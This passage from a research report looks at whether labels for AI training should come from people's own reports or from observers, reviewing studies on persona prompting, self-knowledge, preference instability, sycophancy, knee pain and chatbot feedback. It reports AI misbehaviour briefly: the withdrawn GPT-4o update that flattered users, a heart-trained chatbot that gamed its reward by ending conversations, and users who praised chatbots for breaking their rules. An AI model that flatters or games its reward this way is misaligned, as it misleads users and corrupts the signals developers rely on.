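On general politics, asking judges to predict the other group's reaction instead of giving their own made almost no difference. Kappa averages 0.39 across the six rows either way. On abortion, the predictions were worse. Independents and Republicans had fairly similar reactions to these comments, but each group's predictions matched the other's reactions less well than its own reactions did. The two groups may have overestimated how much they differed.

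For the abortion comments, Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57, but their predictions had essentially no relation to what the Democrats in the study said. A company that hired only Republicans and Independents to judge offence to Democrats would see respectable agreement and have no reason to doubt the labels.

Noise in the groups' own answers may explain some of this failure. Each group's answer was the majority view of only a handful of people, and nobody can predict an answer that would change if different members took part. On 600 comments about guns, nearly all the kappas were close to zero, even between groups' own reactions, which suggests noisy data at least as much as mutual misunderstanding. But noise can't easily explain why the predictions about Democrats agreed so well with each other.

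A perfect score in this study would only mean predicting what most Democrats find offensive. Predicting one Democrat's answer is even harder, because that person may disagree with the majority.

### AI models told to answer as a member of a group

Researchers can prompt a language model to answer as any kind of person, which makes it a cheap substitute for recruiting raters from every group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether the answers resemble those of real group members. They told four models, including GPT-4, to "speak from the perspective of" someone with one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a Baby Boomer or a person with impaired vision.

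The researchers also recruited 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity, based on shared words, numerical representations of meaning, and where the answers fell on a five-point scale. With four models, that makes 24 comparisons for each identity and question.

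When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, this happened in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote that, as a person with impaired vision, it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border.

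Wang and colleagues trace this to the models' training text, which seldom states who wrote it, so a passage that mentions blind people may well be by a sighted person. White people rarely comment on being White, so text that mentions it may often be by other people. Using a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way.

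These counts are less decisive than they seem because the six measures aren't independent: they all use the same answers. The models also date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models that learn from the same kind of text, but they make no claim about models trained in other ways.

The study also included tasks much closer to ordinary labelling, such as explaining whether a message is toxic. On these tasks, the models' answers didn't lean towards the outsiders', because the assigned identity hardly changed what either the models or the people said. This is reassuring about stereotypes, but it gives little reason to expect that assigning an identity would improve labels. Demographic details about the authors also barely helped the models that labelled the 729 posts.

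The models' answers varied less than people's did. Across 100 answers given under the same assigned identity, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. The models also often described non-binary people as struggling to have their pronouns respected, while one real participant said they use both "he" and "they". A model that gives the typical answer for a group will be wrong about members whose answers aren't typical, even if it describes the group accurately.

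Models can predict averages better than they predict one person's answer. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. An experiment's result is usually the difference between two groups' averages. If a model overestimates support for a policy by ten points in both groups, subtracting one average from the other cancels the error, but nothing cancels it when the model labels one person's opinion.

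## How far can people's own reports be trusted?

People's own reports deserve a lot of trust on how they identify, somewhat less on what they feel, and less still on which of two chatbot replies they want. Earlier sections mostly treated an observer's label as wrong when it differed from the person's own answer. Some of those answers were probably wrong too, because people misjudge themselves, click carelessly or have no settled view. But that is a reason to prefer an observer's label only if the observer is more accurate, and strangers rarely have enough information to be.

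### Who has the last word on identity?

Philosophers call the special standing of what people say about themselves "first-person authority". In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009), Talia Mae Bettcher argued that trans people have this authority over their own gender. Turyn's *Gender and First-Person Authority* (2023) explains the two grounds Bettcher distinguished for this authority. The epistemic ground is that people know their own minds better than anyone else does. The ethical ground is that people have a right to settle certain things about themselves, so overruling them violates their autonomy.

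Bettcher bases people's authority to speak about their own attitudes and feelings on ethics because self-knowledge is imperfect. People deceive themselves and make ordinary mistakes about what those attitudes and feelings are. If their authority depended on knowing best, they would lose it whenever someone else knew better.

People who make such mistakes still have a right to decide. In one case Turyn takes from Bettcher, Aaron and Ben are on a date and Ben taps his foot impatiently. Aaron may ask whether Ben wants to go home. If Ben says no, Aaron shouldn't tell him that he does, even if Aaron suspects Ben is wrong. By the same reasoning, a system that overrules users about their gender wrongs them, no matter how accurate it is. But Aaron's duty doesn't make Ben's answer true, so the ethical reason for using people's own reports as labels can't show that those reports are correct about what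 they feel or want.

Self-reports of gender may be different. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, argues that Bettcher's account gives people more than a right to deference. On that account, someone who says "I am a woman" is taking on a category, much as someone does who calls herself a philosopher, rather than describing a fact that was already there. If the claim succeeds, it makes her a woman. It can fail if it is incompatible with her overall pattern of actions and attitudes. To know that it had failed, somebody else would need to know how she understands her gender and how she acts across her whole life, which an annotator with one photograph doesn't know.

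This describes how gender claims work in some trans communities. Bettcher argues that the wider culture uses "woman" to communicate something about the body, and people who use the word that way won't accept that claiming to be a woman can make it true. They are asking about sex rather than gender, and a medical record is a better source for that than an annotator's impression.

Other philosophers think the ethical ground is too strong or too weak. *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* objects that this ground implies an unqualified duty never to reject anyone's claim. It proposes instead a right to recognition that holds when the person can defend the claim against objections. Turyn thinks good behaviour isn't enough. If Dana uses a non-binary person's pronouns while privately believing that they are a man, she still seems to wrong them. Turyn therefore wants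 a theory of gender to explain why others should believe such claims as well as act on them.

Neither objection gives annotators any authority, but self-reported gender labels may still need cleaning. Woollard discusses people who claim to be an "attack helicopter" to mock trans people. A researcher who deletes such an answer is judging that the person was insincere, not that their face shows some other gender.

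The argument applies only partly to race. Ancestry and tribal citizenship don't depend on what a person says, so people can be mistaken about their own. But the better sources are family records and the tribe, not a funeral director judging by skin colour.

### People know what they feel better than why

The best-known attack on self-knowledge is Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. It suggests that people have little or no direct access to the higher-order mental processes by which something they saw or heard led to their response. Sometimes people don't realise that a stimulus affected them at all.

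Most of this objection concerns people's explanations of their feelings and choices. Someone can know they are irritated but blame the traffic when the real reason is that they skipped lunch. The objection therefore applies less to a dataset that asks people what they feel than to one that asks them why they preferred a reply.

Newer evidence is also more favorable to people's explanations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies of choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent. After choosing, participants reported how they thought they had decided. The researchers used a computational model to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the reports. They conclude that people often know how they made such choices, and found participants more accurate than informed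 outside observers.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that people make gross errors even about their current conscious experience. He asks whether joy has one distinctive feel or many, and whether it is in the head or the gut. Most people are far less confident answering these questions than saying how many wheels a car has.

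Emotion datasets usually record something simpler, such as whether the person was angry. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples of this kind, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He reflects sincerely, finds no anger and denies it, but then concedes that he is usually wrong in such situations: "My wife reads my face better than I introspect."

It isn't clear how he knows that she is right, since no instrument measures anger and he may be relying on his own later reflection. She has also known him for years, while a rater may see only a four-second clip. The example shows that someone close can sometimes correct a person's report, but it doesn't show that a stranger's label is more accurate.

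Schwitzgebel also grants that some experiences are hard to be wrong about, such as seeing red when looking at a bright red object in good light, and strong grief may be another. Reports of mild or unflattering feelings are probably the doubtful ones, and he admits that his self-image affects his denials of anger. If many people deny anger for the same reason, averaging their reports won't remove the error. Asking people during the event instead of afterwards would reduce mistakes of memory, but not mistakes caused by self-image.

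### Traits are the best case for observers

Psychologists can check some judgments of personality against behaviour, and observers are sometimes more accurate than the people they judge. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010), 165 people rated themselves, and friends and strangers rated them too. Vazire compared all the ratings with the results of behavioural tests. She expected people to judge themselves more accurately than observers did on traits that are hard to see, and less accurately on traits that are strongly desirable or undesirable.

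WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) reports that people rated themselves more accurately than their friends did on internal matters such as anxiety. Vazire says this is because people can mask their inner feelings. Friends did better on traits such as intelligence. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she writes that people's ratings of themselves on these flattering traits had almost no relationship to reality, with some too high and others too low. Friends were too generous to nearly everyone, but they still gave higher ratings to the people who were actually smarter.

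Larger reviews also find that other people's ratings are useful. Connelly and Ones (2010) combined many studies and found that others' ratings of someone's personality predicted grades and job performance substantially better than the person's own ratings. Seeing the person often didn't make raters much more accurate unless they were also close to the person. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to observe, such as emotional stability. A crowdworker who labels a stranger's video has neither a close relationship nor frequent contact with that person.

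A test can measure intelligence without asking for the person's opinion, so intelligence also isn't a first-person fact. These studies therefore support using friends' reports or tests for some traits, but not using strangers' labels for feelings. In the same Association for Psychological Science article, Vazire advises trusting people about their own mental and emotional lives.

### Overruling a self-rating with a model

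Some researchers replace people's own reports when a language model's labels differ from them. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, used essays that people wrote after reading news stories about harm to people or nature. The writers had rated six of their own feelings, such as sympathy and tenderness, on a questionnaire that gave each of them an empathy score from 1 to 7.

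One writer said "my heart just breaks" for the victims of a war, but gave a self-rating of 1. Two language models, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, scored the essay above 6. Another writer summarised a mining disaster flatly and gave a self-rating of 7, while the models scored that essay below 2. Hasan and colleagues describe such self-ratings as mislabelled, and replaced them in the training data if they were too far from the model's score.

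Their evidence that the writers were wrong is mostly about how observers read the essays. The two models agreed closely with each other (0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha) and much less with the writers. Three of the researchers also reviewed the 20 largest mismatches without knowing which score came from the writer, and by majority vote they preferred the model's score for 18. But they were choosing the score that best reflected the empathy "expressed in the essay", which isn't what the questionnaire measured. A writer who felt little but wrote what the occasion seemed to demand would truthfully score 1. Readers can't tell from the essay whether that happened or the writer misread the scale.

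A further test is more informative because the researchers did not change the self-ratings in the test set. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on different mixtures of labels and measured how well it predicted new writers' self-ratings. The table gives the median of five training runs from the 2025 version of Hasan and colleagues' paper.

| Training labels | Correlation with writers' own ratings | Typical error (root mean square) |
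|---|---|---|
| Writers' own ratings only | 0.536 | 1.356 |
| Llama's score where it differed by more than 4 points | 0.589 | 1.338 |
| Llama's score where it differed by more than 2 points | 0.455 | 1.661 |
| Llama's score wherever it differed at all | 0.483 | 1.655 |

Replacing only the self-ratings that differed most from Llama's scores improved the predictions, as one would expect if some of those ratings were careless. Replacing all the self-ratings made the predictions worse than replacing none, so the writers' answers must have contained information that Llama's scores lacked.

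The improvement is uncertain because the test set had only 83 essays. With that many cases, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.67. The comparison between the models is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because both were tested on the same essays. However, the researchers also tried 13 thresholds on this test set, and the best of 13 results tends to overstate true performance.

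Replacing a true rating can also help when data is scarce. Suppose most people who write that their heart breaks feel a great deal. An honest rating of 1 from one of them can skew a model trained on only a few similar essays, and removing it may improve predictions for everyone else. With unlimited data, removing honest ratings would make the predictions worse.

Replacing the most severely mismatched scores may therefore correct some errors, but replacing scores more widely changes what the labels measure, from what writers felt to what their essays expressed. A more direct check would be to show writers their score soon after they finish and ask whether they meant it.

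### People may not have a preference to report

Sometimes people have no definite want to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the answers used in RLHF may not reflect real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research. In the 1960s, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some issues people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to be answering without having an opinion. In other cases people do care, but construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

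Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM, whose participants rated replies to their own prompts. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged nearly the same prompt and reply twice. In 136 pairs (20%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Forty-four of these pairs involved exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model. One participant typed "Hello", got a friendly greeting back, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

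The researchers judged that people had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and made one up on the spot in 14. This small set of cases was chosen for being inconsistent, so the figures don't show that most PRISM ratings are meaningless. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

For the *PluriHarms* dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the two halves differed by more than random noise.

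The consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could partly explain why consistent raters gave higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model. The raters also judged harm, not which reply somebody wanted, so the 18.6% can't be applied to askers' choices.

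The broader argument does apply to askers, because needing an answer gives them a reason to care about only some of the differences between replies. Someone who asks for help with broken code can run the suggested fix and see whether it works, but may have no settled view about whether the explanation should be warm or brisk, and may go by whichever reply they read first.

How far people's own reports can be trusted depends largely on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose 100 askers compare a long reply with a short one. Sixty of them care about length, and 48 of those want the short reply. If the other 40 choose at random, the short reply wins by 68 to 32. If all 40 pick the long reply because it looks more thorough, it wins by 52 to 48. The labels would then favor the long reply even though every label came from an asker and most askers who care about length want the short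 one.

If someone has no preference between two replies, an outside rater can't recover one. Developers could instead let people answer "no preference", and could check their consistency by swapping the order of the replies and repeating a few comparisons later. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, though, these checks can't show whether people are answering the same question. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both can still answer consistently.

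### Liking an answer and being helped by it

People can also report a real preference for something that doesn't serve them. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that a new reward based on thumbs-up ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

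This is a company's explanation of one failure, and several things changed at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. The next section describes cases where companies trained on users' feedback with better results.

Experiments give clearer evidence that people like flattering advice. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two in 2025, with about 1,600 participants. In one, people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Their ratings accurately recorded what they liked, but a developer who wanted to help people mend quarrels would be training on the wrong measure by using them.

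Outside raters would solve this problem only if they noticed what the asker missed. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people notice when a chatbot endorses a distressed person's version of events. Endorsing here mainly means agreeing with the person about what caused the trouble or who was to blame. It differs from soothing, which acknowledges the feeling, and from reframing, which offers another way to see the situation.

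The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. According to two AI judges, both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model endorsed more and reframed less than it did by default, and as a therapist it did the opposite.

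Next, 94 people recruited online each read a post and its three replies, looking for the same behaviours. About three people judged each reply. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 instances (60%) of endorsing behaviour that two clinically trained raters had both marked. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the three versions about equally helpful, at 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

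With only thirty instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed only modestly about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Endorsement can also be appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated badly, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether any reply did harm.

The people who missed the endorsement were reading replies to somebody else's troubles, as paid raters do. Despite the paper's title, they were not the users who wrote the posts. Those users might have noticed less, because they already believed their own account, or more, because they knew what it left out. The study is therefore at least as much a warning about hiring untrained observers as about asking users. Two AI judges with the same detailed instructions matched the trained raters' average on endorsement better than the lay raters did (0.63 and 0.65,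 compared with 0.41), although AI judges may share blind spots with the model that wrote the replies.

### What each kind of error calls for

Observers deserve more trust than people's own reports when they prove more accurate against some outside standard. They have done so for traits such as intelligence, and mostly when they knew the person well. None of the objections to self-reports of feelings includes similar evidence that strangers judge those feelings more accurately.

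Carelessness, faulty memory and unsettled preferences are reasons to ask better questions. A developer can ask sooner, explain the scale, include "not sure" as an option, and repeat some items to see whether the answers stay the same. These steps also let the developer identify which self-reported labels to give less weight, without letting an observer decide what the person felt or wanted.

Avoiding sycophancy requires a different target, because a user could sincerely give a reply five stars on the first day and still regret following it. A company that builds a chatbot for people in distress could ask users right away whether they felt understood, have trained raters mark whether the replies endorsed a one-sided account of a quarrel, and ask the users a month later how the quarrel turned out.

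## What happens when systems are trained on people's own reports?

In one medical study, a model trained on patients' own pain ratings found signs of pain in X-rays that the standard grades missed. Chatbots trained on users' reactions improved on some tests and got worse on others. Few of these studies changed only the source of the labels, so it is often unclear how much of an improvement came from asking the person. Asking also doesn't always help much. Fine-tuning speech models on actors' self-ratings did little to improve predictions about ordinary speakers.

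### Knee pain: the patient's report and the radiologist's grade

The clearest case is a 2021 study of knee pain by Pierson, Obermeyer and three colleagues, summarised in slides from the National Academies. Doctors commonly grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale of 0 to 4. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since some people with badly worn knees feel little and others with nearly normal X-rays feel a lot. Black patients in the United States also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress. But the grade was developed in the 1950s from research on white British patients, so it might also miss physical causes of pain in other people.

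The researchers used X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and who had answered questions about the pain in each knee. Their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients to predict this score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295. They then compared Black patients' pain with that of other patients whose X-rays looked equally severe, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

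| Severity measure held equal | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's predicted pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained more than the grade did of the gap between lower-income patients and others (32% compared with 16%) and of the gap between patients with and without a college degree (30% compared with 8%).

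The radiologists were grading visible damage, not estimating pain. That is a legitimate target, but doctors then used the grade to help decide whose pain to treat and how. Training on pain scores changed the target to what mattered for that decision. The researchers also trained the network to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, a side task meant to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

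A network of the same design, trained to predict the radiologists' grades instead of pain, reproduced those grades closely (R² of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect), as one would expect of a model that learns to imitate its raters. But the main comparison was between the pain network and the human grades, not between the two networks, so the label wasn't quite the only difference. The pain network's advantage might also have come from its continuous score, which can carry more detail than five grades. The researchers tested this by sorting its predictions into five bins of the same sizes as the grades, and the advantage hardly shrank.

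A more troubling possibility is that the network could recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients on that basis. Its score would then "explain" the racial gap without finding anything wrong with the knee. The network can't have relied on race alone, because it predicted pain better than the grade within each racial group. The best evidence against the shortcut comes from a version trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned it. That version still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute this difference to what a network can learn from a more diverse group of knees, though some use of race as a shortcut could also contribute.

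The network was much better at explaining the average gap than at predicting one person's pain. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. At 16%, the typical error is only about 8% smaller than it would be from guessing the average score for everyone.

A second team, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), got a similar result from the same patients in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. Their model used more than 50,000 X-rays of single knees and accounted for 14% of the variation in pain. It flagged about 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, but at a slightly looser pain threshold it also flagged 39% of the knees that weren't painful enough to count. It recognised only 13 of 88 knees that radiologists had graded 4 but for which patients reported little pain. A model trained to detect severe pain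 was about 96% accurate but found just 4 of the 472 severely painful knees. As in the scowl example, accuracy is misleading here because severe pain was rare.

The difference could still matter for treatment. Pierson's team simulated a rule under which people are considered for knee replacement if they have both severe pain and severe arthritis. Using the network's score instead of the grade, while counting the same total number of knees as severe, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that these additional patients would benefit from surgery. The team also couldn't establish which features of the knee the network used, and a surgeon would want to know that before operating.

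According to the slides, the hard part is finding the data. Every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays paired with the patient's account of the pain are much rarer. This study was able to use data from a government-funded project that had collected both for years.

### Asking chatbot users about the message they just sent

A company with a live product can collect self-reports from its users. Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, worked with Echo Group, a company whose free chatbot recommends products. Three of the paper's six authors are affiliated with the company.

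A small language model checked each message for topics the company wanted information about, such as how soon the user meant to buy something. If enough of these topics were relevant, a pop-up showed the user four questions, each answered with one click or one word. Someone who asked how to make a blanket, for example, might be asked whether it was a gift or for personal use. Users earned $0.08 per answer and could ignore the questions. In October and November 2025, the system showed 54,977 of these surveys and collected 185,548 answers.

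In the recommendation system, several models each guessed one fact about the user, such as the urgency of a purchase. A "selector" chose which guesses to pass to the part that picks a product. The selector also estimated how uncertain each guess was, and the system asked users about the uncertain ones. Their answers corrected the models that had made those guesses. Clicks on the resulting advertisement trained only the selector, because a missing click doesn't show which guess was wrong.

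Users clicked on 7.52% of the ads that this system produced and 1.40% of those from an established advertising company. The first rate is about 5.4 times the second, an increase of roughly 437% (the paper gives 537%). The difference is too large to be chance, even though the company's ads received only 24 clicks.

The comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of the labels, however. The other company chose banner ads by matching keywords, while Echo Group's system had a language model write each ad to fit into the conversation. The products came from different catalogues, and the banner ads ran for only eight days. Any of these differences could have affected clicks. A matched test would train the same system once on users' answers and once on outsiders' guesses, then run both versions with the same ads. Even that test would not measure whether people were glad to have bought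 the product, because a click shows only that an ad attracted them.

Ma and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison, without the ads. They asked others to guess how users had answered 1,962 questions about their own feelings, each with four possible answers. The guessers were three language models, crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, and 30 volunteers whom the researchers briefed individually and called experts. The experts saw a sample of 300 questions. Three guessers of the same kind answered each question, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

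| Who guessed | Matched the user | Kappa among the guessers | All three agreed on | Matched the user when all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 33% | 0.07 | 13% of questions | 37% |
| Experts | 42–43% | 0.12 | 15% of questions | 63% |
| Language models | 42–43% | 0.36 | 38% of questions | 51% |

The language models agreed with each other far more than the experts did, but their answers were no closer to the users' own. Even when all three models gave the same answer, they were wrong about half the time. The experts' 63% is based on only 46 questions, so it could easily be off by more than ten points.

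Low scores don't prove that the users' answers were meaningful, because careless clicking would be unpredictable too. Ma and colleagues therefore tested whether a user's answers helped to predict that user's other answers. They gave a language model five earlier questions with answers and had it predict the user's answer to a new one, varying only the source of those five answers. With the users' own answers, the best of three models was right 46.9% of the time, compared with 43.6% with the experts' guesses and 42.7% with other language models' guesses. Across the three models, accuracy was 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points higher with the users' own answers than with the best outside source.

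The comparison of label sources is fair, and the gain is real but small. Some of it may come from answering habits, since a person who always picks the mildest option is easy to predict from their own answers. The questions were also odd. A language model wrote the answer options, and one user who had asked about dyeing hair with coffee had to describe their feelings about the smell by choosing from "Frustrated", "A bit annoyed", "Neutral" and "Wanting to avoid it", none of which suits someone who likes the smell of coffee.

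### Image collections that ask the people in them

The main efforts to collect demographic labels by asking people have produced test sets rather than training sets. In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains more than 10,000 images of people. The company paid nearly 2,000 participants from over 80 countries, according to ETCentric's *Sony Debuts Benchmark for Measuring Computer Vision Bias* (2025). EMARKETER's *Sony AI launches consent-based data set to expose algorithmic bias* explains that participants gave informed consent and can have their images removed on request. People whose images were scraped from the web for other collections had neither option.

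Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes a dataset for evaluating whether computer-vision systems work fairly and robustly for different people, cameras and lighting. The makers compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found that it has more self-reported labels, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Meta's Casual Conversations v2, a 2023 collection of videos from seven countries, sensibly divides the labelling between subjects and observers. Paid participants stated their own age and gender, and annotators labelled their apparent skin tone.

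Testing a gender classifier against people's own answers can reveal errors that observers' labels would hide. To find out whether those answers also make better training labels, researchers have to train a model on them. The classifier might not improve, because a portrait may not contain the information it would need.

The main limitation of these collections is their size. FHIBE's makers acknowledge that it was challenging and expensive to create, and it is tiny compared with web collections such as LAION-400M. It includes two thousand people from 80 countries, an average of 25 per country. If 2% of them were non-binary, there would be 40 of them, and a measured error rate of 10% for that group could be off by about nine percentage points either way. Collections this small can show that a system fails badly for a group, but they will miss smaller differences. They also leave out people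 who don't want a company to have their picture, and those people may differ from the ones who agree.

### Learning from what users say next

Chatbot users give something like self-reported labels without being asked. For example, a person who replies "I said YES or NO only" shows what they wanted from the previous answer. Chatbot companies have huge numbers of these follow-up messages, and researchers have tried several ways of training on them.

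In the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a model learns from its own second thoughts. The model first receives the conversation up to its reply, and the researchers record how probable it finds each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word). They then show it the user's next message as well and record the probabilities for the same reply again. The training signal for each word is

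log(probability after seeing the follow-up / probability before)

Suppose a user wants a one-word answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Before the complaint, the model might give "water" a probability of 0.6 at that point in the reply, and afterwards 0.05. The signal for that word is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes it less likely in similar situations. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns little.

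The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations that others had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges replies. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The other two models mostly improved slightly. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval.

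These results compare a model before and after training, so they don't isolate the effect of what users said. One way to isolate it would be to repeat the training with each reply paired with a follow-up from someone else's conversation. The judge in AlpacaEval is also an outside observer, so a higher score doesn't show that the people who wrote the follow-ups would have been happier.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, did use a matched baseline, and their results were less encouraging. They took conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again, once given only that request and once also given the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people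 were mostly trying out different chatbots.

| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly simple questions written for the test. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it hurt every time. Both Vicuna models trained using complaints scored below 26.0, Vicuna's score before any of this training.

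Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are clearer, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes strays from instructions it should just follow. The mathematics of prediction supports this explanation. Suppose someone asks for a chart, then for a label on its vertical axis. The model learns to produce the labeled chart from the original request, which doesn't mention a label. At best, it learns what people who make such requests usually want.

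The scoring may also partly explain the disappointing results. When a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS conversations, it preferred the one written with knowledge of the complaint only 19% of the time if it saw just the original request, and 48% of the time if it saw the complaint too. A judge that doesn't know what the user said next will often mark down an answer that suits that user. But 48% is still no better than chance, so hiding the complaint from the reward model can't fully explain the results.

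Reading follow-ups also reintroduces an observer, because a person or model has to decide which messages are complaints. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this and checked it against their own labels for whole conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Two human annotators agreed with each other much better, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

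Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS, many came from people who were trying to get the chatbot to break its rules and praised it when it did. Their praise accurately reported what they wanted, but a company wouldn't want to train on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell ordinary users from those trying to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

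Politeness can hide dissatisfaction. For example, someone may thank a shopping assistant and leave without buying anything. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes that a model could learn to predict what users do, such as making a purchase, returning an item or repeating a request, and check its predictions against what happens. A return or cancellation can also reveal a problem that the user couldn't see during the conversation, although only after a delay. The proposal is untested over long periods, and behaviour is ambiguous too, since someone may abandon a purchase simply because their train has arrived.

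*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* has the strongest experimental design in this group. The developers trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions and randomly assigned live users to one of three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. Versions trained harder to earn hearts received more of them, and random assignment leaves little doubt that the training was responsible. But the version trained hardest also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Hearts were both the training signal and the measure of success, so the count alone would have made that version look the best of the three. The developers noticed the problem by reading the replies.

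Feedback should be most useful for learning one person's tastes, because the model doesn't have to average over people who want different things. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on reactions from a simulated user, another language model with a fixed profile that favored short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and it adapted when the researchers reversed the user's tastes. However, the language model that played the user also judged the answers, and real people are less consistent and say less about what they dislike.

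### Asking before answering

A chatbot can also ask what the person wants before it answers. In the earlier example, a model that couldn't tell who wanted a long answer and who wanted a short one could satisfy at most the 60% who wanted a long one. A model that first asked "short or detailed?" could in principle satisfy everyone.

Questions are a nuisance, though, so they need to earn their place. Let p be the share of people who want the most popular answer, a the chance that a question gets a usable reply, and c the annoyance of being asked, measured as a fraction of the value of a satisfying answer. A model that guesses satisfies a share p. A model that asks satisfies those who reply usefully, guesses for the rest, and annoys everyone a little, so its value is a + (1 − a)p − c. Asking is better when

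a(1 − p) > c

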